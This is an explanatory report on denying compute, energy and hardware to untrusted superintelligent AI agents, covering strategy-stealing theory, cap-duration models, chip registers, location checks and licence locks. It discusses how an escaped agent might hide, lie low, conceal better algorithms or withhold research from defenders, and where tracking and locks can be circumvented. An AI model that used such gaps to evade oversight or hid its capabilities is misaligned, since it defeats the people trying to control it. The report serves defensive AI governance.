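# Denying compute, energy and matter to untrusted superintelligent agents

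## What resource denial means, and why compute, energy and matter are the targets

Resource denial is a proposed way to live safely alongside untrusted AI agents. It means keeping an agent's computing power, energy and physical means below a chosen level by withholding supply, refusing access or cutting off what the agent already has. Here, an agent is untrusted if its goals conflict or may conflict with those of its overseers, or if nobody can check its goals. Defenders are the people, institutions and trusted AI systems that try to stop such an agent from taking power or doing grave harm.

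Much AI safety research tries to give agents good goals or to catch them acting on bad ones. Resource denial is a fallback in case both efforts fail. The question is whether defenders can keep an agent they don't trust from getting the compute, energy and matter it would need to defeat them. This question is most pressing for superintelligent agents, which far surpass people in every strategically important activity, because defenders would be unlikely to outwit one. All the evidence is indirect, because neither superintelligent agents nor an economy run by AI systems exists yet.

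### What each resource gives an agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the premise behind resource denial the resource constraint thesis. The thesis is that money and energy help an agent whatever its goals, and that an agent cannot run without compute. It builds on the older idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Defenders can therefore know which resources an agent will need without knowing its goals.

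Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, in practice mostly specialised chips in data centres. An agent's most direct use for it is to run more copies of itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. An agent that doubles its chips can quickly double its number of copies, each as skilled as the original. More compute also lets a copy work faster or longer on a problem, or produce many candidate answers in parallel and keep the best. Finally, an agent can use compute to train successors, whose performance improves fairly predictably with the amount used in training.

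Training needs far more than running does, and this matters for where defenders would draw a line. A frontier training run typically takes tens of thousands of chips. A limit of 4,000 chips would therefore rule one out, and would still leave room for about a hundred copies of the agent. (Better software lowers both requirements over time, so the same limit means less each year.)

Energy runs the chips and cools them. In a 20,000-chip cluster analyzed by Sastry and colleagues, each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers together draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. At the same rate, a few dozen chips draw 30 to 60 kilowatts, about as much as a few dozen American homes. Electricity is therefore a serious constraint on an agent that wants to train a successor, but almost none on one that only wants to keep existing. Unlike chips, electricity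 has to be supplied continuously.

Matter includes chips, robots, factories and raw materials. It becomes more important over longer periods. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to the *AI Chip Sales* database from the research group Epoch AI, though the exact lifetime is disputed. An agent that cannot make replacements depends on whoever can. Until it has robots, it also has to hire, persuade or deceive people whenever it wants something moved or built. Money can help it get all of this, but only while somebody is willing to sell.

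### Four ways to deny a resource

Defenders could block production. For chips, this means controlling the factories that make them (fabs) or another chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that controlling them gives control of everything downstream. Blocking production is slow and doesn't affect chips that customers have already installed.

They could also refuse to sell or lend. Most AI developers rent their chips remotely from cloud companies, and Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring those companies to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If these five companies refused to serve an agent, it would lose access to most of the market, unless it could pass itself off as an acceptable customer. The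 remaining 29% still amounts to millions of high-end chips.

A third method is to let the agent have resources but track them, and to revoke access if it misbehaves. A register of chips and their owners would help, as would monitoring inside data centres. Sastry and colleagues argue that a provider can easily expel hackers from its machines after detecting them, and that unusual energy or compute use could reveal them. This argument depends heavily on detection, and an intruder that understands the monitoring better than its operators do would be harder to detect than a criminal gang.

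The remaining option is physical cut-off, which means disconnecting the power or the network. Anyone who has a chip can cut it off this way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, shows why this is harder with an agent that has already spread. Keeping network equipment disconnected might contain a rogue AI even after the power comes back, but the agent would probably lie low, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but it would be very expensive. The paper also reports a more unusual proposal by Vermeer (2025), which is to release "digital vermin", simple AI programs that multiply through computer systems and compete with the rogue agent for resources. Vermeer was unsure that they could compete effectively.

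### Three kinds of target

How well resource denial works depends on where the agent operates. The first case is an agent working inside a company's budget. The company owns or rents the chips and can cut the agent's allocation at any time, but it may not want to, because the agent is useful and more compute makes it more useful. The agent may also run close to the company's private code and to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sastry and colleagues give this closeness as a reason why internal use can be riskier than public release.

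By contrast, everyone has a motive to stop a copy running outside its owner's control, but nobody controls its hardware. Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect which computers a single copy is running on, because it needs so little compute. Defenders would do better to target its growth. To become dangerous on its own, the copy would have to rent, buy or steal many more machines, and defenders might notice it each time it did.

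The last target is an AI-run firm, or a whole sector of them, that owns its assets lawfully. Arbel and colleagues recommend creating such firms, which they call "A-corps." An A-corp has identifiable human owners and AI management. It can hold property, including compute, and each of its legal acts carries a digital certificate that ties the act to the firm. Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to have resources so that courts can fine the firm or seize its assets, which would give the AI managers, who need those assets, reason to obey the law.

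This is close to resource denial but also in tension with it. The threat of confiscation works on an agent that expects to remain subject to the law, but much less on one that could win outright, and letting AI-run firms accumulate compute makes such an agent more likely. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly organised A-corps to waste their money and compute and fail, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. Coherent goals make the survivors easier for a court to deal with, but presumably also better at keeping what they have.

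### From chip factories to compute governance

The idea of restraining AI through hardware is older than the current industry. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that dates largely from 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked whether states could delay whole brain emulation, the running of a human brain as software. Emulation would need enormous computing power, and therefore further generations of cheap processors, which only advanced fabs could supply. Fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing, and their fabs cost billions of dollars each and were too large and unusual to hide. Gwern argued that national militaries could do lasting damage to these fabs, though terrorists could not.

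Gwern's main comparison was with nuclear weapons. Observers in the 1940s expected the bomb to spread everywhere, but seven decades later only a handful of countries had it, and newcomers' designs were crude. Gwern concluded that states can suppress the most advanced forms of a technology much more easily than older, simpler ones. He was less hopeful about political will, because China seemed unlikely to join any agreement and the United States had declined to attack the Soviet bomb programme even though the case for doing so was far stronger than any case for bombing a chip factory.

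Stopping further advances in chips would have been enough for Gwern's purpose, because brain emulation needed chips that did not yet exist, but it would not stop an AI agent that runs on chips already sold. Gwern expected slower hardware to favour AI built from better algorithms over emulation.

By 2024 the largest AI models depended on huge clusters of specialised chips, and Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, revived the argument in a stronger form. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI, chiefly data and algorithms, and gave four reasons why compute is the better point of control.

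Large amounts of compute are detectable because an AI supercomputer fills a building the size of several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a lot of power. A determined owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what runs in it.

Compute is excludable, too. A chip can't do two users' work at once, and whoever holds it can shut others out. Nobody can shut others out of a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also easier to quantify than talent, which has no good unit of measurement, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

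Finally, few firms make the chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020 and relied on a single supplier for its most critical machines. They also reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Design looks less concentrated now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Nvidia's two shares measure different things, but the big buyers clearly have alternatives to it. They still depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips in American data centres.

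Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four properties, but rated a trained model "low" on both detectability and quantifiability. This is a problem for resource denial because the trained model is the agent. Their case is strongest before the agent exists, when its developers still need a vast cluster, and weakest once a copy has escaped. They also recommend that governments leave small-scale compute alone to protect privacy, but that is where an escaped copy would run. These limits don't refute their argument, which is mainly about regulating developers.

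Later work with more drastic aims also depends on governments and companies complying. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI or halt it worldwide. It would rely heavily on controls on specialised chips, and they present its design as a set of open research questions.

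### The scale of what defenders would have to control

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year.

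The largest known AI data centre in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates rely on sources such as satellite images and permits, and are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In September 2026 the group's catalogue of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

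When compute grows this fast, an absolute cap, which is a fixed ceiling, becomes tighter over time as long as the growth goes to the defenders. Suppose that in September 2024 defenders had capped an agent at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the world's largest AI data centre at the time, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, that was about a fifteenth of the size of Colossus 2. A relative cap, which is a share of what the defenders have, would let the agent grow along with them.

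The unit used to set a compute cap also matters. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If newer chips account for part of that gap, an agent that replaced old chips with new ones could run more copies of itself without exceeding a cap set in H100-equivalents.

Resource denial can work as a safety strategy only if defenders can set limits on compute, energy and matter, whoever controls those resources keeps to the limits even when breaking them would be advantageous, and an agent within the limits is weaker than its defenders. The third condition is the least certain. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining the power to take over. If that holds even for an agent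 with few chips, defenders would need superintelligent allies, and those allies could take over if they cooperated with one another. Resource denial therefore depends on the hypothesis being false at some resource limit that people can actually enforce.

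## Theory: when a resource lead keeps defenders ahead

The best-known argument that a large lead in resources would keep defenders ahead comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He named its central premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof technique in game theory in which one player copies the other's winning strategy. Christiano was asking who would shape the long-run future if people shared the world with an AI that had different goals, but his answer also bears on how small an untrusted agent's share of resources has to be.

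### The strategy-stealing argument

Suppose that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human goals, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could use whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence. Each group should then expect to do as well as the AI, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

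Christiano states the assumption in terms of flexible influence, which its holder can later use for any purpose. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a human group of similar size has a comparable one that gains about as much flexible influence. He does not need to cover strategies that gain none. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that if an AI acquired some resources and simply turned them into paperclips, people would lose only those resources. The danger comes from an AI that turns a small share into a large one.

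The same essay uses investment funds to show why growth matters more than the initial loss. An investor with $100 loses half to a competitor, which then triples its money every year while the investor only doubles the rest. After ten years the competitor has about 58 times as much, or 98% of the total. A large fund that had given away a tenth of its money could avoid falling behind by splitting the rest into nine smaller funds that each invest exactly as the competitor does.

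The mathematics behind Christiano's argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, *X*. Taylor proved a result for symmetric games, in which swapping players along with their actions swaps their shares. A coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize on average. This holds for any *X*, provided the coalition knows its rivals' policy. Setting *k* to 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

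The proof follows the informal argument. The majority forms *k* − 1 groups the size of the rival coalition, and any players left over do as they like. Each group picks its members' actions at random, using the same probabilities as the rival. By symmetry, all *k* groups, including the rival, have the same expected share, so the rival's is at most 1/*k*. The groups act independently and don't have to share secrets with one another, which is useful because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

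A narrow majority gets a weaker guarantee. In one game, five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays $1, and those who picked the other colour split the money. Two allies can pick one colour each, and the remaining three will then lose money as a group whatever they choose. If we convert the payoffs into shares of a fixed prize, the three make up 60% of the players but can get only 50% of the prize. Minorities have no guarantee. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular number take everything, so a majority that secretly agrees on a number can leave the others with almost nothing.

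### Where the symmetry breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, but still thought it a good enough approximation to reason from. Other alignment researchers have accepted much of the list and concluded that the assumption is more or less false. The disagreement matters for resource denial because several of these failures would let an agent with few resources beat defenders with many.

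Christiano considers a difference in skill the most important failure. If people can build very capable AI but can't give it their own goals, building it helps the AI's goals and not theirs. Knowing a rival's strategy is also useless to someone who can't carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, something no human player can do. More detailed knowledge helps. A fund without machine-learning engineers could still copy a competitor's trading model if it had the code and data. The essay gives this as a reason to value interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. Against a superintelligent agent, though, the human groups would need trusted AI systems of roughly equal skill, and safeguards such as human approval would slow those systems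 down.

Taylor's theorem also assumes that the majority knows its rival's policy, but an agent planning a takeover would hide its plan, and copying a successful first strike afterward would be useless. Supporters of the argument reply that it only requires an equally good strategy to exist, and that people could find one themselves. This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because the theorem applies even to a game in which whoever strikes first wins everything. People would win that game 99% of the time because 99 human groups would be as ready to strike as the AI. Real societies don't behave like this, and a society that did would be a terrible place to live.

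Taylor's games leave out strategies that work by destroying things, because the prize is always the same size. An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. It could even threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. People can't copy this threat because they would lose what they are trying to protect. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is, but he pointed out that machines rely on complicated infrastructure, which may be more of a liability than people's reliance on ecosystems.

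Finally, people want to use their resources for things besides competing. If the AI invests all its resources in future influence and people invest a tenth of theirs, the AI's 1% of resources becomes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano expects this to be a one-time gain, which the majority might partly recover through taxes. AI systems may also have goals that are easy to write down, which would make it easier for them to combine their resources than for people, who have to agree on how to run a joint venture.

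Christiano thinks that in practice a large majority could stop the minority without having to copy anything. Stopping the minority is much closer to resource denial than copying is. Whether it would work depends on how hard it is to attack and how hard it is to stop an attack.

### Attack, defence and the share an agent needs

The offence-defence balance is the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. If attacks take few resources, an agent with a small share of resources can win. Defenders who hold most of the resources can invest enough to make themselves safe, as long as further investment keeps improving their defences.

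The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this contest, in which one AI gets a head start and tries to disable a later one. The attack succeeds if the time it takes is shorter than the defender's lag plus the time needed to prepare a defence:

attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 units of time on average, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the attacker has about a 0.3% chance of winning, given modest uncertainty about each number. If the lag is 60 and an attack takes 6, with the same defence time, the attacker is almost certain to win. The time needed to develop the AI systems makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both sides.

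Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein convert compute, material resources and intelligence into time, so in their model resource denial lengthens the attack. A cap that also restricts the defenders' own AI systems would lengthen the defence too, and could cancel the benefit.

They suspect that offence currently has the advantage, at least when neither side invests much. Their main evidence comes from cybersecurity and draws on Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019). An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If each side finds one, the attacker's flaw is still open 99% of the time. If the defender repairs 90 and the attacker finds 10, the attacker has a 67% chance of finding at least one open flaw. With the attacker still finding 10, that chance drops to 10% if the defender repairs 99, and to zero if the defender repairs all 100.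 Heavy investment eventually favours the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued, but in this example a ninefold lead is far from enough.

Nobody has measured what share of the world's resources an agent would need to win. One critic of Christiano's argument guessed it was as low as 0.25% with current technology, but gave no calculation.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider multipolar worlds, in which many powerful AI systems exist and none dominates, safer than a world with a single winner. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, there is only a 10% chance that a single winner would be on people's side, whereas about a tenth of the systems in a large population would be. People could also form alliances, as small countries do. The main risk is that people would become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

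Those who think a multipolar world could be stable argue that an attacker has to stay hidden at every stage, because defenders need to notice it only once. Bigger attacks leave more traces, and accomplices may reveal the plan. On this view, a rational agent won't attack if detection is likely enough and punishment severe enough. Sceptics reply that this assumes defenders can survive the attack, punish the attacker and watch everywhere an attack could be prepared. A superintelligent agent might build up its forces underground or in space, use a weapon that nobody had foreseen, and need no accomplices. Deterrence would then fail, but resource denial might still work, because the agent would need energy and matter to build anything in secret.

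People also disagree about whether society can make itself hard to take over. Researchers at the think tank RAND hypothesize that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligent agent, such as encryption, limits on bandwidth, and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from other networks. RAND's most persuasive suggestion is to require several people to act together before anyone can bypass a control. If five people had to agree, and an agent had an independent 30% chance of persuading each of them, it would have only a 0.2% chance of persuading all five. But the attempts may not be independent, because an argument or bribe that works on one person may well work on the others.

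Critics answer that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards, as when the Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap. Hardening a whole society would also take years, which might be too long if AI improved quickly. Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defence, but only if every route to takeover has them, because an agent that can win with a pathogen doesn't have to break into computers. Even supporters of defensive AI rate biology as strongly favouring offence and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, though they call these ratings speculative. They also note that defenders, unlike attackers, have to obey the law. But defenders can openly call on money, staff and the authorities.

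Hardening raises the share of resources an agent needs to win, while resource denial lowers the share it has.

### How long a cap lasts

The model below measures strength in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, because the same chips do more as software improves. The model is an illustration, and its starting shares are invented.

Let *s* be the agent's effective compute as a share of the defenders', and let *r* be the share at which it could win. If the agent gains on the defenders at a constant rate *g*, its share after *t* years is *s*·e^(*gt*). The cap fails when this reaches *r*, which happens after

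*t* = ln(*r*/*s*) / *g* years.

Suppose defenders hold the agent to 1% and it needs 10%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If only the agent gets this gain, the growth rate *g* is ln 6, or 1.79, and the cap fails after about 1.3 years. If both sides gain equally, *g* is zero and the ratio stays constant. If the agent's efficiency rises sixfold a year and the defenders' fourfold, the cap lasts 5.7 years.

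Lowering the cap on the agent's share tenfold, to 0.1%, adds only another 1.3 years. Hardening society until the agent needs 50% instead of 10% to win adds about 11 months. Defenders gain more by keeping up with the agent's software. Reducing its yearly advantage from sixfold to twofold would make the original cap last 3.3 years, and matching its gains completely would make the cap last indefinitely. None of this helps if the agent can already win with less than it has. If the guess of 0.25% is right, a 1% cap fails on the first day.

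The cap would also last longer if the defenders' hardware grew. If their compute grew 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the world as a whole, and the agent's stayed fixed, the 1% cap would last about 2.8 years even if only the agent got the sixfold software gain.

These calculations assume that the danger depends on the agent's strength relative to the defenders'. Some capabilities could be dangerous however strong the defenders are, such as designing a pathogen for which no countermeasure exists. Defenders would then need an absolute cap on the agent's resources. If they set the cap at a thousandth of what such a capability requires today, and the requirement falls sixfold a year, the cap stops being low enough after ln 1,000 / ln 6, or about 3.9 years, even if the defenders benefit from the same gains.

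To keep the 1,000-fold margin, defenders would have to cut the cap sixfold every year, or halve it roughly every five months. A limit of 4,000 chips would fall to about 19 after three years. Few owners would accept such cuts on hardware they had paid for, especially if the agent was doing useful work.

Counting chips is enough to check an absolute cap. Checking a relative cap also requires knowing how efficient the agent's software is, which can't be learned by counting chips. An agent that had found a better algorithm would have good reason to hide it.

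### How fast software improves

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To get it, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

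Results for individual families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability, their central estimate rose to ninefold. They also had to assume that software gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test that assumption.

That assumption matters a great deal for an agent with little compute. Many innovations help only slightly or even do harm in small training runs, and become more valuable as runs get larger (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). An agent confined to small runs would therefore miss much of a frontier company's progress.

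In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured small-scale progress directly by training models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work). At that scale, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Because the recipes and datasets were public, defenders could have used them too. The slower rate of progress would not limit an agent that copied a model someone else had trained at full scale.

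Much of the progress at the frontier seems to come from software. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

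Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to pace AI development with limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. The limits would be a kind of absolute cap on what a model can do, rather than on its chips. But later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 with a loss of 0.876. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. These figures don't directly test the sixfold estimate because they measure capability, not compute saved.

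Anthropic has already lowered one absolute threshold. When it backed California's AI safety law SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold alone could miss some capable models. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets only about 1.3 years of progress.

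Software may also be improving faster. METR, an evaluation group that studied Anthropic with access to internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI systems now do much of the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers capabilities as a whole, not just efficiency. But if *g* did double, both kinds of cap would last half as long.

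The table applies the different efficiency estimates to the two caps in the model, assuming in the relative case that only the agent benefits.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Relative cap (1% held, 10% needed) | Absolute cap (1,000-fold margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small training runs | 3.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
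| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, upper end | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |

For a relative cap, the sixfold row probably overstates the gain an agent could make alone. The whole AI industry produced that gain, with many researchers and enormous amounts of experimental compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so an agent with 1% of the defenders' compute should make discoveries more slowly, unless it is a much better researcher. The agent could also use everything the industry publishes, but so could the defenders. This would not change the ratio, so only discoveries that the agent keeps to itself count towards *g*.

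An agent that does a company's research is in a much stronger position, because it works with the company's compute and could hold back some of what it finds. Defenders who rely on such agents to keep their software up to date can't be sure they are getting all the gains, so the calculation also has to include how trustworthy their AI systems are. An agent that could build its own chips and power plants would also add hardware growth to *g*, at a speed that depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

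## Chip tracking and on-chip locks: designs and tests

Before defenders can cap anyone's compute, they have to know how many chips exist and who holds them. No government seems to keep a complete register of AI chips. The most practical proposals for one are meant to stop people from smuggling American chips into China, not to contain AI agents. But an escaped agent that wanted its own hardware would need someone to buy or steal chips for it, and a register that exposes smugglers could also expose the agent's accomplices.

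### A register from factory to scrapyard

A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and record every sale or move. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already has part of this information from licence applications and export filings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that those records show what a company has received, not what is in its buildings now. The records also become less reliable further down the supply chain, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and any of them can forge a document. Avellar and Grunewald rate paperwork checks as the least effective way to verify where chips are.

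Inspectors can instead visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the register. This works well but is expensive, and serial numbers can be faked. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers prepared dummy servers with serial-number stickers for an inspection. Inspectors therefore also need to check that the machines run and, ideally, verify each chip's identity electronically.

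A cheaper method is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner has secretly moved 1% of its chips, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 40 chips out of 100,000 are missing, which is about enough to run one copy of a frontier model, that chance falls to 11%. Sampling can therefore catch a company that diverts chips in bulk, but it would probably miss an accomplice who takes a few servers.

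A register also has to track chips after they break, until somebody destroys them in front of a witness, because someone might repair them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would discard 450 a year, and anyone who could repair them all would have enough to run about 11 copies of the agent.

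### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could fill some of the gaps between inspections. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

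*d* ≤ ½ × *t* × 200 km.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. That circle is often too wide to show which country the chip is in, but measuring from several landmarks narrows the location to the area where all the circles overlap.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the timing method on rented Nvidia chips, using public internet probes as landmarks. Nobody was trying to mislead the test. With 169 probes, they placed a B200 chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the chip within 79 km of that probe. An older V100 had no probe that close, and they could place it only within 270 km of its declared site. In another run, the smallest circle from 30 landmarks had a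 radius of 3,168 km, and timing alone could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik.

A fast reply proves that whatever answered is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light, but a slow reply proves nothing about location, because networks are often slow and an owner can add delay. Defenders would therefore need landmarks close to where the chips belong, and would have to treat the absence of a fast reply as a reason to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of this size. They also note that the method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

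A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what the chip is running. An agent that rents time in a registered data centre, or breaks into one, runs on chips that pass every check. Location verification can therefore help to stop an agent from accumulating its own hardware, but it can't detect an agent running on hardware that belongs to someone else.

The check also works only if the right chip answers. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with advanced laboratory equipment might extract a chip's secret key, because Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist such attacks. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. Across 24 H200 chips and 480 runs, one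 new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

Twenty-four chips are few compared with the millions a register would hold, and Tee and Happel have yet to test whether fingerprints survive transport and changes in temperature. Their program also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in its running time would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty to the timing of the reply, equivalent to 2,900 km of distance.

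Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, reports the identity, condition and location of chips. Customers install it themselves. Nvidia chose not to let it switch chips off, which Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, attributes to worries about backdoors. The software was optional at first, so smugglers could decline it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

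The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is probably a few per cent of the world's AI compute at most. The same article reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how audits will verify location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

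### Locks that expire and limits on linking

Tracking only alerts defenders to a problem. An operating licence would let them respond remotely, because a chip would stop working unless a regulator renewed it. Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, the regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for a particular chip, and a secure part of the chip would check the signature and expiry date. The regulator would not renew the licence if the owner sold the chip to a forbidden customer or refused an inspection. CNAS (2024) suggested linking early versions to the terms of export licences and delivering them as firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware.

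If chip licences last 30 days and expire at staggered times, a stolen chip runs for another 15 days on average. One-day licences would cut this to half a day, but then a day's failure of the licensing servers could stop every chip that relied on them, including the defenders' own. Whoever held the signing keys could license an untrusted agent's chips or shut down everyone else's, so defenders would have to protect the keys from the agent they were trying to restrain.

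Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's AI chips contain secure cryptographic modules, and in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed that a similar module in an Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Fist (2024). But the customers a company protects its software from are weaker attackers than a government, let alone a superintelligent agent. CNAS considers today's versions of the technology too weak against sophisticated circumvention, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, and the countries that have such chips would need to coordinate to put the lock in every chip.

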